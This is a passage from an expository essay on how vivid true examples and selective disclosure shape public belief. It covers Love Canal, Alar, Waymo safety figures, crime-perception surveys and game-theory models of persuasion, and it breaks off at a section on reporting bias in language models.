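All ten neighbors are now raising the alarm. A visitor would find one alarmed resident in the first case and ten in the second, although the dump and the neighbors are the same in both. The visitor also couldn't tell how many of the ten believe the dump is dangerous and how many just don't want to seem heartless.

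If a reassuring test result had raised the thresholds of the next two people from 2 to 3, nobody would have joined the first two speakers. The same result might have little effect once ten people are speaking. Real people also consider who is speaking, not just how many, so the example shows only that a small difference can have a large effect.

### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several unusually wet years, and the local press began to report residents' fears.

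Lois Gibbs, a housewife, read these stories in 1978 and went door to door to organize protests. She urged residents to tell doctors about every symptom, even one as minor as having five pimples instead of last month's three. That August, the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the state agreed to move 239 families.

In May 1980, the New York Times reported on its front page that a study had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Someone had leaked the study before other scientists could review it, and it later proved badly flawed. That month, residents held two Environmental Protection Agency officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites, initially at a cost of $1.6 billion over five years.

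Kuran and Sunstein consider this a costly mistake. They argue that nobody has proved that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", was a significant risk to anyone, and that the government could have saved more lives by spending the money on problems such as smoking.

The contamination at Love Canal was real. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, describe chemical odors, fires and minor explosions before 1976, and many volatile chemicals in the air of nearby basements. In blood samples taken while people still lived there, those closest to the canal also had higher levels of two of the chemicals.

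It's harder to say how much harm the chemicals did. New York State followed former residents through 1996:

- Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, found no clear difference in overall death rates from the rest of the state.
- Residents had 304 cancers, 5% fewer than expected. Bladder cancer was 44% more common than expected and kidney cancer 48%, but both differences could be due to chance.
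- Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents*, found significantly more premature births than expected among children born there before the relocation. Boys born between 1983 and 1996 also had more birth defects than expected, though this could be chance.

Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* concludes that residents weren't especially prone to early death, cancer or birth defects. That is fair for deaths and for cancer as a whole, but the evidence on births is less reassuring because of the premature births before the relocation.

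The follow-up also can't show what would have happened if everyone had stayed. If moving away prevented illness, residents' good health afterward would make the alarm look unnecessary. But half of them had lived there for at least eight years, so a very dangerous exposure would probably have caused a noticeable rise in cancer. The group was young, however, and some cancers may have appeared after 1996. On balance, the contamination was real and may have harmed some babies, but residents' fears went well beyond the evidence.

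The alarm also had benefits that a count of illnesses at Love Canal leaves out. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, notes that people called it a "warning signal" for other communities. Changes to the Superfund law in 1986 created a federal agency to study the health of people near such sites, which helped pay for the follow-up. According to EPA's *America's Children and the Environment* (2022), studies over 25 years have found possible links between living near contaminated sites and birth defects, particularly of the heart and the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Kuran and Sunstein themselves accept that activists "sometimes perform vital social services" by drawing attention to problems people have ignored.

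### Alar

In 1989, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. Early results from the manufacturer's tests had linked high doses of a substance in Alar to tumors in rodents. The group used these results to estimate that Alar would give cancer to between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed. The television program *60 Minutes* presented the story in front of a red apple with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned for people to hear the message repeatedly from many outlets within a short time.

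Demand for apples fell sharply, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The EPA estimated the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market within the year.

Kuran and Sunstein blame a cascade, in which officials and scientists had little to gain from urging calm about a danger to children. They also mention David Rall and Philip Landrigan's opposing view that the warnings rested on solid science. Even the EPA's lowest estimate implies roughly 80 to 100 cancers among the 20 to 26 million children in the environmental group's calculation. Someone could reasonably consider that too many for a chemical that mainly helped apples stay on the tree and look better.

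The alarm over Alar started from an estimated rate, not a misleading anecdote. Publicity can multiply a doubtful statistic as well as a true story, and a better statistic may not undo the effect. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which participants read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. They would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times as high. If parents felt the same way about Alar, a much lower estimate would have done little to calm them. But willingness to pay isn't a judgment of probability, so parents may have understood the new figure.

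Kuran and Sunstein chose Love Canal and Alar because they thought these cases illustrated their theory well, and they joke that they are exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic. Their examples can therefore show that costly cascades are possible, but not how often public alarm is mistaken.

### Telling a cascade from a justified alarm

In a cascade, people become concerned because others are. Concern can also rise suddenly without one, as when a plane crash frightens millions of people who each hear about it separately.

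Comparing the number of separate cases with the number of mentions is a useful check. If a disease goes from 10 cases a year to 12 while articles about it go from 20 to 600, most of the new concern comes from publicity. But publicity can also increase the number of reported cases, as Gibbs's advice about pimples probably did. Records that don't depend on whether people are worried, such as the cancer registry and birth records in the Love Canal follow-up, are therefore better.

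Another check is to ask people anonymously. If far fewer people express concern in a secret ballot than at a public meeting, some of those at the meeting were probably protecting their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein expect people with their own information, such as doctors who treat the disease, to be harder to sway. If these people become alarmed before the publicity starts, there is more reason to take the danger seriously.

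These checks show how a belief spread but don't establish whether it is true. Kuran and Sunstein's examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights and campaigns against smoking, and smoking does kill. A person who suspects a cascade still has to examine the evidence about the danger itself.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars now pose the same problem. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from running its driverless cars on freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions.

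Waymo also says that its cars have been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles through June. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. A newspaper could therefore run a true story about a different Waymo injury crash every week for three and a half years, even if the cars are much safer than human drivers.

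Waymo produced the 82% figure itself and has an obvious interest in it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, provides some independent support. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may be weak evidence about the current version.

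An average can also hide large differences. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The average is even less informative about freeway construction zones, which probably account for a tiny share of the miles. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the injury figures.

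One person who drives into a construction site reveals little about other drivers, but Waymo's cars run similar software, so a fault in one may well exist in the others. After similar incidents in May led to a restriction and corrective changes, the cars kept entering construction zones. This is good evidence that Waymo hadn't fixed a specific fault, but almost no evidence that its cars injure more people than human drivers do. California's decision fits that distinction reasonably well, since it took the cars off freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets.

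## Why people believe crime is rising when it is falling

Homicide gets far more news coverage than its share of deaths would justify, and for most of the past two decades most Americans have believed that crime was rising while it fell. The coverage may contribute to this belief, but people also learn about crime from politicians, neighbors and their own experience. Researchers can use surveys to partly check which of these sources matter.

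### The gap and its recent narrowing

Since 1989, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether there is more or less crime in the country than a year earlier. Lopez and Graham (2026), in *Perception and Reality*, a report for the Council on Criminal Justice, found that an average of 69% said "more" between 2005 and 2024. Over the same period, the recorded crime rate fell 47%, from 3,973 to 2,119 per 100,000 people, according to The Washington Times (2026). From 1989 to 2024, a majority said "more" in every year Gallup asked except 2000 and 2001. Some of those majorities were right, because crime did rise in some years, but people who always answer "more" will be right in those years whether or not they noticed the rise.

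The gap has recently narrowed. The share saying "more" fell from 77% in 2023 to 64% in 2024. It was 49% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025), and 46% in November 2026. The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, notes that 46% is the lowest figure since 2001.

CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026) reports that the Justice Department called the 2025 drop in violent victimization the largest since 1973. The Council expected a 2025 homicide rate of about four per 100,000, the lowest since 1900. Yet in Gallup's 2025 poll, only 33% of respondents said there was less crime than a year before.

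### Which crimes to count

Gallup doesn't specify which crimes it means when it asks whether crime is rising, so whether the public is right can depend on the measure used. Esberg and Mummolo (2018), in *Explaining Misperceptions of Crime*, compared the answers with ten official measures. In 2006, 82% of respondents were wrong if judged by total crime or property crime, but only 27% were wrong if judged by violent crime or homicide, which rose that year.

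The official figures also have gaps. Police can record only the crimes they learn about, and victims report fewer than seven in ten of most kinds of violent crime. Records can also depend on what police look for. Presley Center (2026) gives the example of drug arrests, which rose from about 581,000 in 1980 to more than 1.58 million by 2000 as the War on Drugs expanded. That problem doesn't affect the 47% drop, which measures violent and property crime, not drug offenses.

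The National Crime Victimization Survey avoids both problems by asking people whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported. Its results sometimes differ from police figures. Crime in America's *Washington Post Says Social Programs Dramatically Reduced Homicides*, an article on a commentator's website, cites a 44% increase in violent victimization for 2022 and 2023 and contrasts it with falling reported crime in most cities. So people who told Gallup in 2022 that crime was rising had support from a respectable source.

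But the two sources agree about the long run. The survey's rate of violent victimization fell from 79.8 per 1,000 people in the 1990s to 23.3 in 2024. The survey can't measure homicide because it relies on interviews with victims, but the FBI's homicide figures can be checked against those from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Vital City's *Crime on the Ground — and How It’s Experienced* notes that both show a big rise in homicides during the pandemic and a sharp fall afterward.

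Vague wording can't explain the gap either. Esberg and Mummolo asked more precise questions in their own surveys, one of which paid people to encourage sincere answers, and still found comparably high rates of error.

### How remembered cases could suggest a rise

The availability heuristic explains how people judge whether something is common, but Gallup asks whether crime has increased. A steady supply of murder stories could make crime seem common without making it seem to be rising.

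Forgetting might help explain why people think crime is rising when it is falling. Suppose someone hears about 100 crimes last year and 95 this year, and now remembers 15% of last year's and 30% of this year's. They can recall about 15 older cases and 28 newer ones, so crime seems to have nearly doubled even though it fell by 5%. The same thing would happen every year, which fits the persistent majorities in Gallup's polls who say crime is rising.

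With these invented numbers, though, crime would have to fall by more than half in a year before this person noticed any improvement. The real falls in 2025 were much smaller, yet many people changed their answers. Either people partly allow for forgetting, or they also use other information.

### The neighborhood and the nation

If the news makes people think crime is rising, it should affect their views of distant places more than of their own area, where they have other evidence. Survey results fit this prediction well. In 2025, 49% of Americans told Gallup that crime was up nationally, but only 30% said it was up in their own area. The gap was wider when people rated how serious crime was, with 49% calling it an extremely or very serious problem in the country and 12% saying the same of where they lived.

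These answers don't contradict each other, since crime could be soaring in a few places and falling in most. Many people seem to picture it that way. *What Midterm Voters Said About Crime* (Asher, 2026) describes a survey of 113,000 people in which very few considered crime a major problem in their own community, but most considered it one in big cities.

Big cities' reputations are a poor guide to their current crime rates. Gallup asked in 2026 how safe people thought 16 cities were. Asher points out that five of the six cities rated least safe were on track for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. A murder rate that is low for Chicago might still be high for a small town, so a low safety rating isn't necessarily wrong. But the poll suggests that people who don't live in a city are slow to learn that it has improved.

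Lopez and Graham analyzed about 7,500 Gallup interviews from 2009 to 2021 and found that people whose households had suffered more types of crime in the past year were more likely to think crime was rising, both locally and nationally. A burglary at home is memorable but provides almost no evidence about crime across the country. People in counties with more property crime were also more likely to say national crime was rising, but the county's rate of violent crime made no clear difference. Esberg and Mummolo had earlier found no link between local crime and errors about the national trend, so the evidence on local crime is mixed.

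None of this shows that the news causes the difference between national and local views of crime. People who generally think the country is going downhill while their own lives are fine would give the same answers.

### Less crime news in Italy

People who watch a lot of crime news worry more about crime, but they may watch it because they are worried. Mastrorocco and Minale (2018), in *News Media and Crime Perceptions*, avoided this problem by using a change that viewers didn't choose.

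Between 2008 and 2012, Italy switched from analogue to digital television one region at a time, on dates that depended on old broadcasting infrastructure. Households went from about seven free national channels to more than 50. The six main channels, three of them public and three owned by Silvio Berlusconi, had been broadcasting about twice as many crime stories as their independent competitor, La7. Their share of prime-time viewing fell from 82% to 60% over the four years. Nearly all of the new channels' viewers watched ones that carried no news, and as a result many Italians began seeing less crime news.

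Mastrorocco and Minale compared regions that had switched with regions that hadn't yet, using a yearly household survey that asked people to name the country's three most important problems. Across all ages, people named crime slightly less often after the switch, but the difference could have been due to chance. There was almost no change at first among people under 50. The probability of naming crime fell by 4.6 percentage points among people aged 50 to 65 and by 5.2 points among those over 65.

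Other checks make it less likely that these results are a chance finding from comparing several age groups. Older Italians watched more television and used other media less. The effect grew by about 1.5 points for every extra half hour of daily viewing. It didn't appear before the switch, and there was no significant effect among older people who watched no television. Recorded crime didn't change significantly at the switch either.

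The switch took only about 8 points of viewing share from the main channels, so it removed just a small part of people's crime news. That may partly explain why the effect was only five points, when 57% of all respondents named crime. A larger reduction might have had a larger effect, but we can't tell from the study how much larger.

The main limitation is that the study measured whether people named crime as a top problem. They could stop naming it and still believe crime was rising, as about 80% of Italians did at the time. Viewers also lost partisan coverage along with the examples of crime, because most of those channels favored Berlusconi's coalition, for which crime was a winning issue. The study is good evidence that television affects how much older people care about crime, and weaker evidence that true examples distort their estimates.

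### A change of president

Since the 2024 election, Republicans and Democrats have moved in opposite directions. Asher gives the share of each who said crime had risen:

| | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 90% | 35% | −55 points |
| Democrats | 29% | 45% | +16 points |

In 27 of the 32 years with data, supporters of the president's party were less likely than their opponents to say that crime was rising, although both groups were asked about the same country. This is hard to explain by memory, because a Republican who could recall dozens of murders in 2024 could presumably still notice them in 2026. News outlets might have changed their coverage after Donald Trump returned to office, but it would have taken an extraordinary change to move one party by 55 points.

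Party loyalty can't explain the whole improvement either, because Democrats moved much less than Republicans. Suppose the new president shifted both parties by the same amount *s* in opposite directions, while everything else shifted everyone by *c*. Then

c − s = −55 and c + s = 16, which gives c = −19.5 and s = 35.5.

So about 20 points of the Republicans' change would have happened without any partisan effect. Independents provide a rough check, since they have no president of their own party to defend. The share who said crime was rising fell 19 points, from 68% in 2024 to 49% in 2025 (Washington Times, 2025). The close match is partly luck, because the independents' figures stop a year earlier and the two parties needn't react equally strongly. Still, it suggests that something besides party loyalty made people less likely to think crime was rising, and the actual fall in crime is the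 obvious candidate.

Lopez and Graham found that party made no significant difference once they took other factors into account, but this is compatible with a large partisan effect that changes direction with each new president. One of those factors was whether people approved of the president, and much of the effect of party probably comes through that approval. They also pooled interviews from 2009 to 2021, when both parties held the presidency, so opposite swings would partly cancel out.

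The same cancellation limits how much of the long-run gap party loyalty can explain. Loyalty explains well which party's supporters think crime is rising, but not why the average share who thought so stayed near 69% under presidents of both parties.

### Jobs and murders

Lopez and Graham report their results as changes in odds, which are hard to picture. If 69% of people say crime is up, the odds are 69 to 31, or about 2.2. Cutting those odds by 55% brings them to about 1, or 50% of people. The table shows the same calculation for other characteristics.

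| Characteristic | Change in the odds of saying national crime is up | What a 69% share would become |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of the president | −55% | 50% |
| Is a man rather than a woman | −50% | 53% |
| Thinks it's a good time to find a job | −30% | 61% |
| Household suffered one more type of crime | +30% | 74% |
| Is one step more conservative on a five-step scale | +16% | 72% |

Being a recent victim of crime apparently matters less to people's views of national crime than what they think of the president or the job market. These are associations, and some people may approve of the president because they think crime is falling. But crime is unlikely to make someone think it's a good time to find a job, so a general sense of how things are going probably influences their answers.

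*Fear of Crime in the U.S* (Lopez and Graham, 2026), a survey of 2,000 people, found that fear of particular crimes was most strongly associated with general worries, such as losing a job or falling ill, and visible disorder, such as litter and drug use. About 43% of respondents were at least a little worried about being murdered, though only 6% thought it likely. Because people can fear a crime without thinking it likely, the survey can't explain why they misjudge the crime trend.

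People may judge crime in general by homicide. Lopez and Graham found that answers to Gallup's polls followed large changes in the national homicide rate more closely than they followed total crime. This would fit availability well, since murders are the crimes people hear about most. But the match is loose. Homicides rose by 31% from 2019 to 2020, while the share of people who thought local crime was rising fell from 43% to 38%. That share peaked at 56% in 2022, and 77% said national crime was rising in 2023, although killings nationwide had peaked in 2021. People may have been slow to notice both the rise and the fall, but with so few large changes in homicide to study, the apparent pattern could easily be a coincidence.

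Lopez and Graham found that a county's homicide rate, used in place of its violent crime rate, made no difference to people's answers. If murders do affect opinion, they seem to do so mainly through national news rather than local events.

### Telling people the figures

Telling people the crime trend makes their answers more accurate, as it should if they simply didn't know it. In Esberg and Mummolo's experiments, official statistics raised the share of correct answers, sometimes by more than 40 percentage points. The statistics helped substantially less when they appeared inside a news article about a violent crime. This is some of the most direct evidence that an anecdote weakens the effect of a crime statistic. But readers may also overlook a figure more easily in the middle of an article. A fair test would put the same figure in an equally long article about something else.

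Politicians can also undermine crime statistics. When a prominent member of their own party told people to distrust crime data, their answers became modestly less accurate, and they became less confident in both their answers and the statistics.

Esberg, Mummolo and Westwood (2020) ran six experiments with more than 11,000 people for *The Stability of Criminal Justice Policy Views*. In one comparison, only about 20% of people who received no figures knew which way homicide had been moving, compared with over 70% of people who received them. Guessing between "up" and "down" would have been right about half the time, so the first group had picked up a false belief rather than simply lacking information.

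Participants might have been repeating a number they had just read. Esberg and colleagues found similar results when they put unrelated tasks between the figures and the question, but a longer delay is a better test. Larsen and Olsen, in *Reducing Bias in Citizens’ Perception of Crime Rates*, mailed people the true burglary figures in a field experiment with a survey panel of 4,895. The figures substantially reduced misperceptions, and the effect was still detectable several weeks later.

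That is surprising given how quickly people forgot statistics about restaurants and bicycles in the product-review experiment. A letter about burglary may have been easier to remember because few people would have received other burglary statistics that week. It may also be enough to remember that burglary is less common than you thought, even after forgetting the exact number.

Esberg and colleagues found that correcting people's beliefs about crime had virtually no effect on their support for policies such as mandatory minimum sentences, even when people accepted the new figures. False beliefs about crime trends may therefore do less to sustain harsh policies than reformers hope, and a correctly informed public might vote much as it does now.

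### How much availability can explain

Availability plausibly explains part of the long-run gap. It fits the difference between national and local views and explains how frequent reports of murder could keep people pessimistic through years of falling crime. The Italian study adds evidence that crime news affects older viewers' concerns, which shifted by about 5 points with a modest change in what they watched.

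Vivid examples are a poor explanation for the partisan swings, which are much larger than any effect of examples that these studies have measured. The long-run average also has another plausible explanation, which is that people rarely see the trend and assume things are getting worse. They would give the same answers as people who remember too many murders, and both groups would give more accurate answers after seeing the figures.

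None of the surveys can separate these two groups, because none asked people which crimes they remembered. Hertwig and colleagues did this for causes of death, and the same method would work for crime if researchers asked people to list the crimes they recall from this year and last, then checked whether those who list more recent ones are also more likely to say crime is rising. It's reasonable to think availability contributes to the 69%, but until someone does such a study, any figure for its share would be a guess.

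## What a speaker can do by choosing among true examples

Editors, charities and companies choose which true cases the public sees. Economists study this choice as a game between a sender, who has the evidence, and a receiver, who sees only what the sender shows. The sender can't lie, so any distortion has to come from which evidence the sender shows.

### A salesman who can't lie

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzed a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when a buyer purchases more. He can report or conceal each fact but can't misreport it. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is concealing something, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters.

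To see why, imagine the only fact about a product is its quality grade, from 1 to 5. A salesman with a 5 will show it. Buyers then know that a hidden grade is at most 4, so a salesman with a 4 does better to show it than to let buyers lump his product in with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until buyers can conclude that any hidden grade is a 1.

This no longer holds when the buyer can take in only a few of the facts, because the salesman then has an innocent reason to leave some out. Milgrom showed that this game has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing) in which the salesman reports only the most favorable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled on average, but he learns less than he would from hearing all the facts.

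A customer may learn almost nothing from a true fact about a product if the salesman has many facts to choose from. The salesman can find something impressive to report whether the product is good or bad, just as a journalist can find a harmed patient whether a drug's risk is 2% or 10%.

### The anecdote game

Milgrom's salesman cares only about sales, but many speakers also want their audience to be roughly right. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models such a speaker.

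Take a clinic that sells a weight-loss treatment. The true average loss is θ, which the receiver doesn't know. The clinic has treated n patients, and each patient's result is θ plus random variation. It shows the reader exactly one result, which it can't alter, and the reader then chooses an action *a*. The payoffs are

reader: −(a − (θ + M_R))²

clinic: −(a − (θ + M_S))².

The reader and the clinic each want the action to equal the truth plus a personal shift, M_R for the reader and M_S for the clinic, and a miss twice as large is four times as bad for that side. We can think of the action as the reader's commitment to the treatment, measured by the weight loss that would justify it. If M_R is 0 and M_S is 0.4 kg, the clinic wants readers to act as if the treatment removed 0.4 kg more than it does. Both sides know these shifts, the number of patients and how much results vary.

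If readers took the result at face value, the clinic would look for a patient who had lost 0.4 kg more than average. Readers who expect this will subtract 0.4 kg. The clinic then needs a patient 0.8 kg above average, readers subtract 0.8 kg, and so on. The escalation ends only where extreme patients become scarce. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that in equilibrium

target − average exaggeration = M_S − M_R,

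where the target is how far above the truth the clinic aims, and the average exaggeration is how far above the truth the patient it shows turns out to be.

The table applies this to a clinic with 100 patients. Their results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 kg and a true average of 3 kg, which the clinic knows.

| Extra effect the clinic wants readers to act on | Result it looks for | Result it shows, on average |
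|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 3.0 kg | 3.0 kg |
| 0.4 kg | 12.4 kg | 12.0 kg |
| 4 kg | 17.0 kg | 13.0 kg |

A disagreement of 0.4 kg is enough to make the clinic show a patient who lost four times the average. With a disagreement of 4 kg, the patient it shows lost only one kilogram more, because the clinic can't show anything better than its best result, which averages 13.0 kg.

### What a rational reader loses

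A reader who knows that the clinic always shows its best result subtracts about 9 kg from the 12 kg result, so the clinic gains nothing on average. But the reader's corrected estimate is still typically off by 1.7 kg. If the clinic and the reader wanted the same thing, the clinic would show the patient closest to the true average, and the estimate would typically be off by 0.07 kg. The corrected estimate is about as accurate as one from a like-minded clinic that had treated only three patients.

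If results follow a bell curve, enough patients make up for the clinic's bias, because the best result becomes more predictable. But for the Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values, Haghtalab and colleagues show that a like-minded sender with two anecdotes is more useful than an expert with any number, if the expert's preferences differ enough from the receiver's. So people who prefer to hear from those who share their views aren't necessarily being closed-minded.

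The clinic suffers too, because it persuades no one and readers make less accurate decisions. It would do better to commit in advance to showing the most informative anecdote. For bell curves and similar distributions, if the clinic has enough anecdotes to choose from, the most informative anecdote is the most representative one, however much the clinic and its readers disagree. With very few anecdotes, a slightly biased choice can be better. This commitment is hard to make credible, because once readers trust the clinic, it can gain by showing a patient who did slightly better. A newspaper might be able to make a credible commitment if it has a reputation to lose.

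### A reader who doesn't correct

Readers who take the clinic's best patient as typical can be very wrong. If patients' results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 tends to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true average, and this gap grows slowly as the number of patients increases.

| Patients treated | Best result, in standard deviations above the truth | Best result if the true average is 3 kg | True average implied by a best result of 13 kg |
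|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 kg | 13.0 kg |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.2 kg | 6.8 kg |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13.0 kg | 3.0 kg |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 18.4 kg | −2.4 kg |

The clinic with the most patients knows most about the treatment and could inform readers best, but it can also mislead them most.

The last column shows why even a careful reader may struggle. A testimonial from someone who lost 13 kg could come from a small clinic with an excellent treatment or a huge clinic whose patients gain weight on average. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the reader knows how many patients there were, but advertisements rarely give the number.

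Naive readers are misled most when other readers are skeptical. The clinic's patients lose 3 kg on average, and it wants readers to believe they lose about 3.4 kg. If everyone took testimonials at face value, it would show a patient who lost about that much. It shows the patient who lost 12 kg because it expects readers to discount the result, so anyone who doesn't will overestimate the average by 9 kg.

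### How many people correct

Selection neglect means treating hand-picked examples as if they were a random sample. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people make this mistake even when they know exactly how the examples were picked.

Participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of six numbers drawn by a computer, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three.

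In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 150, 110 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average. The best estimate was therefore 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. Participants' mean answer was 119.4, compared with 109.8 in a control group that also saw a 70 in place of each missing number.

Few people consistently made a partial correction. About half the participants followed a stable rule, and 87% of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. An average error can therefore hide the difference between a group that is badly misled and one that isn't misled at all.

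Participants had passed a test on the rules, and feedback on six earlier tasks didn't reduce their neglect of the numbers they couldn't see. A reminder to consider those numbers cut the neglect by about half. Many also ignored numbers that the computer had left out at random, when there was no bias to correct. Enke concludes that the missing numbers often don't come to mind. If so, a testimonial page that mentioned the patients it left out might mislead fewer people, though the experiment didn't test this with real testimonials.

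In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), Farina, Fréchette and colleagues had people play a version of Milgrom's game. Senders could show one or three pieces of evidence from a pool of up to 50. As the pool grew, senders showed more favorable evidence and receivers became more skeptical, but their guesses were still too high. Receivers made errors of similar size when senders hid evidence and when senders picked the best of it. Picking caused more error overall because it was far more common.

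When the truth was unfavorable, a minority of senders consistently declined to show the favorable evidence that would have deceived the receiver. Requiring senders to fill every available slot would do little to stop the others from deceiving receivers, because senders with a large pool of evidence hardly ever leave a slot empty.

### Hearing from both sides

Hearing true examples from an opponent as well doesn't necessarily correct a reader's estimate. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which a fifth of all observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows 9s and the other shows the same number of 4s, a reader who averages them gets 6.5, because the 9s now look as common as the 4s.

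Their solution is to give each side equal opportunities rather than equal time. Imagine that each side registers ten studies before anyone knows the results, and that a withheld study leaves an empty space. One side will typically have two 9s to show, and the other eight 4s. The average of the studies shown is (2 × 9 + 8 × 4) / 10 = 5, even though both sides have selected their evidence and the reader hasn't corrected for it.

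The solution fails if both sides can use their empty spaces to make the studies they show more prominent. The two 9s together then count for as much as the eight 4s, which brings the average back to 6.5. The solution also requires someone to register the studies in advance, so it suits clinical trials better than news stories.

### Steering what people remember

A speaker can also influence which true examples people remember, without presenting any. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models a sender who makes favorable memories easier to recall and unfavorable ones harder. The receiver knows about this and corrects for it, but doesn't know how many memories they failed to recall.

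In the simplest case, a voter thinks a policy is as likely to work as not and has one relevant memory, which points the right way 80% of the time. The voter normally has a 50% chance of recalling it. A politician raises that chance to 90% if the memory is favorable and lowers it to 10% if it is unfavorable.

| What comes to mind | Share of voters without steering | Share with steering | Belief that the policy works |
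|---|---|---|---|
| A favorable memory | 25% | 45% | 80% |
| An unfavorable memory | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% without steering, 26% with it |

The average belief is 50% in both cases. Steering backfires on voters who recall nothing, because they infer that a favorable memory would probably have come to mind if they had one. But it helps a politician who needs voters to be at least 75% sure, because it raises the share of voters who are that sure from 25% to 45%.

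Being able to steer a voter's memory can make disclosing evidence less attractive to a politician. In a version of the model where the politician must choose between the two, Leung finds that politicians facing a demanding voter disclose only strong evidence. If the voter demands near certainty, they disclose none.

Leung also proves that strong steering can make people with very many memories almost certain of something false, even though they correct for it. They correct for a typical number of forgotten memories, but they have forgotten far more. Such people may be rare. With the recall rates above, and if the number of memories follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts), a voter would need about 3.5 times the average number of memories before the misleading ones outweighed the correction.

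Real voters probably don't correct this well. Leung compares the correction to the ease-of-retrieval effect, which large replications failed to find, and many of Enke's participants ignored numbers missing from a screen in front of them. If voters who recalled nothing stayed at 50%, steering would raise the average belief from 50% to 62%.

### Learning how a listener reacts

A sender who deals with the same person repeatedly, such as an online marketplace or an AI assistant, can also learn how strongly that person responds to evidence. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, assume that the receiver moves only part of the way from their earlier belief to the correct one:

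new belief = (1 − α) × earlier belief + α × correct belief,

where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a merchant thinks 25% of orders are fraudulent and checks an order only if the risk seems to be at least 60%. If α is 0.7, a warning has to justify a belief of 75%, because 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 75% = 60%. A marketplace that wants as many checks as possible could flag every fraudulent order and add harmless ones until only 75% of its warnings were right, which would get a third of all orders checked. If the merchant updated correctly, the marketplace could get 42% of orders checked with warnings that were right only 60% of the time, so the stubborn merchant receives more accurate warnings.

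The marketplace doesn't know the merchant's bias, α, at first, but it can start with warnings that are more accurate than necessary and gradually add false alarms until the merchant ignores a warning. Pan and colleagues prove that the total loss from learning this way grows only with log log T, where T is the number of interactions. Going from a thousand interactions to a million raises log log T from about 1.9 to 2.6, so a sender with many interactions loses very little by not knowing the receiver's bias in advance.

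The formula covers people who underreact to evidence, but someone who gives one story as much weight as 89 patients overreacts. A sender could presumably detect overreaction too, by showing weaker and weaker examples and seeing which ones still persuade.

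## How text that favours the unusual shapes what language models know

A collection of true examples can be unrepresentative even if nobody is trying to persuade anyone, because people write about what seems worth mentioning, and the most common things rarely do. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. For example, the share of news coverage each cause of death gets doesn't match its share of deaths. Reporting bias also affects language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they learn about the world largely from text.

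### What people leave out

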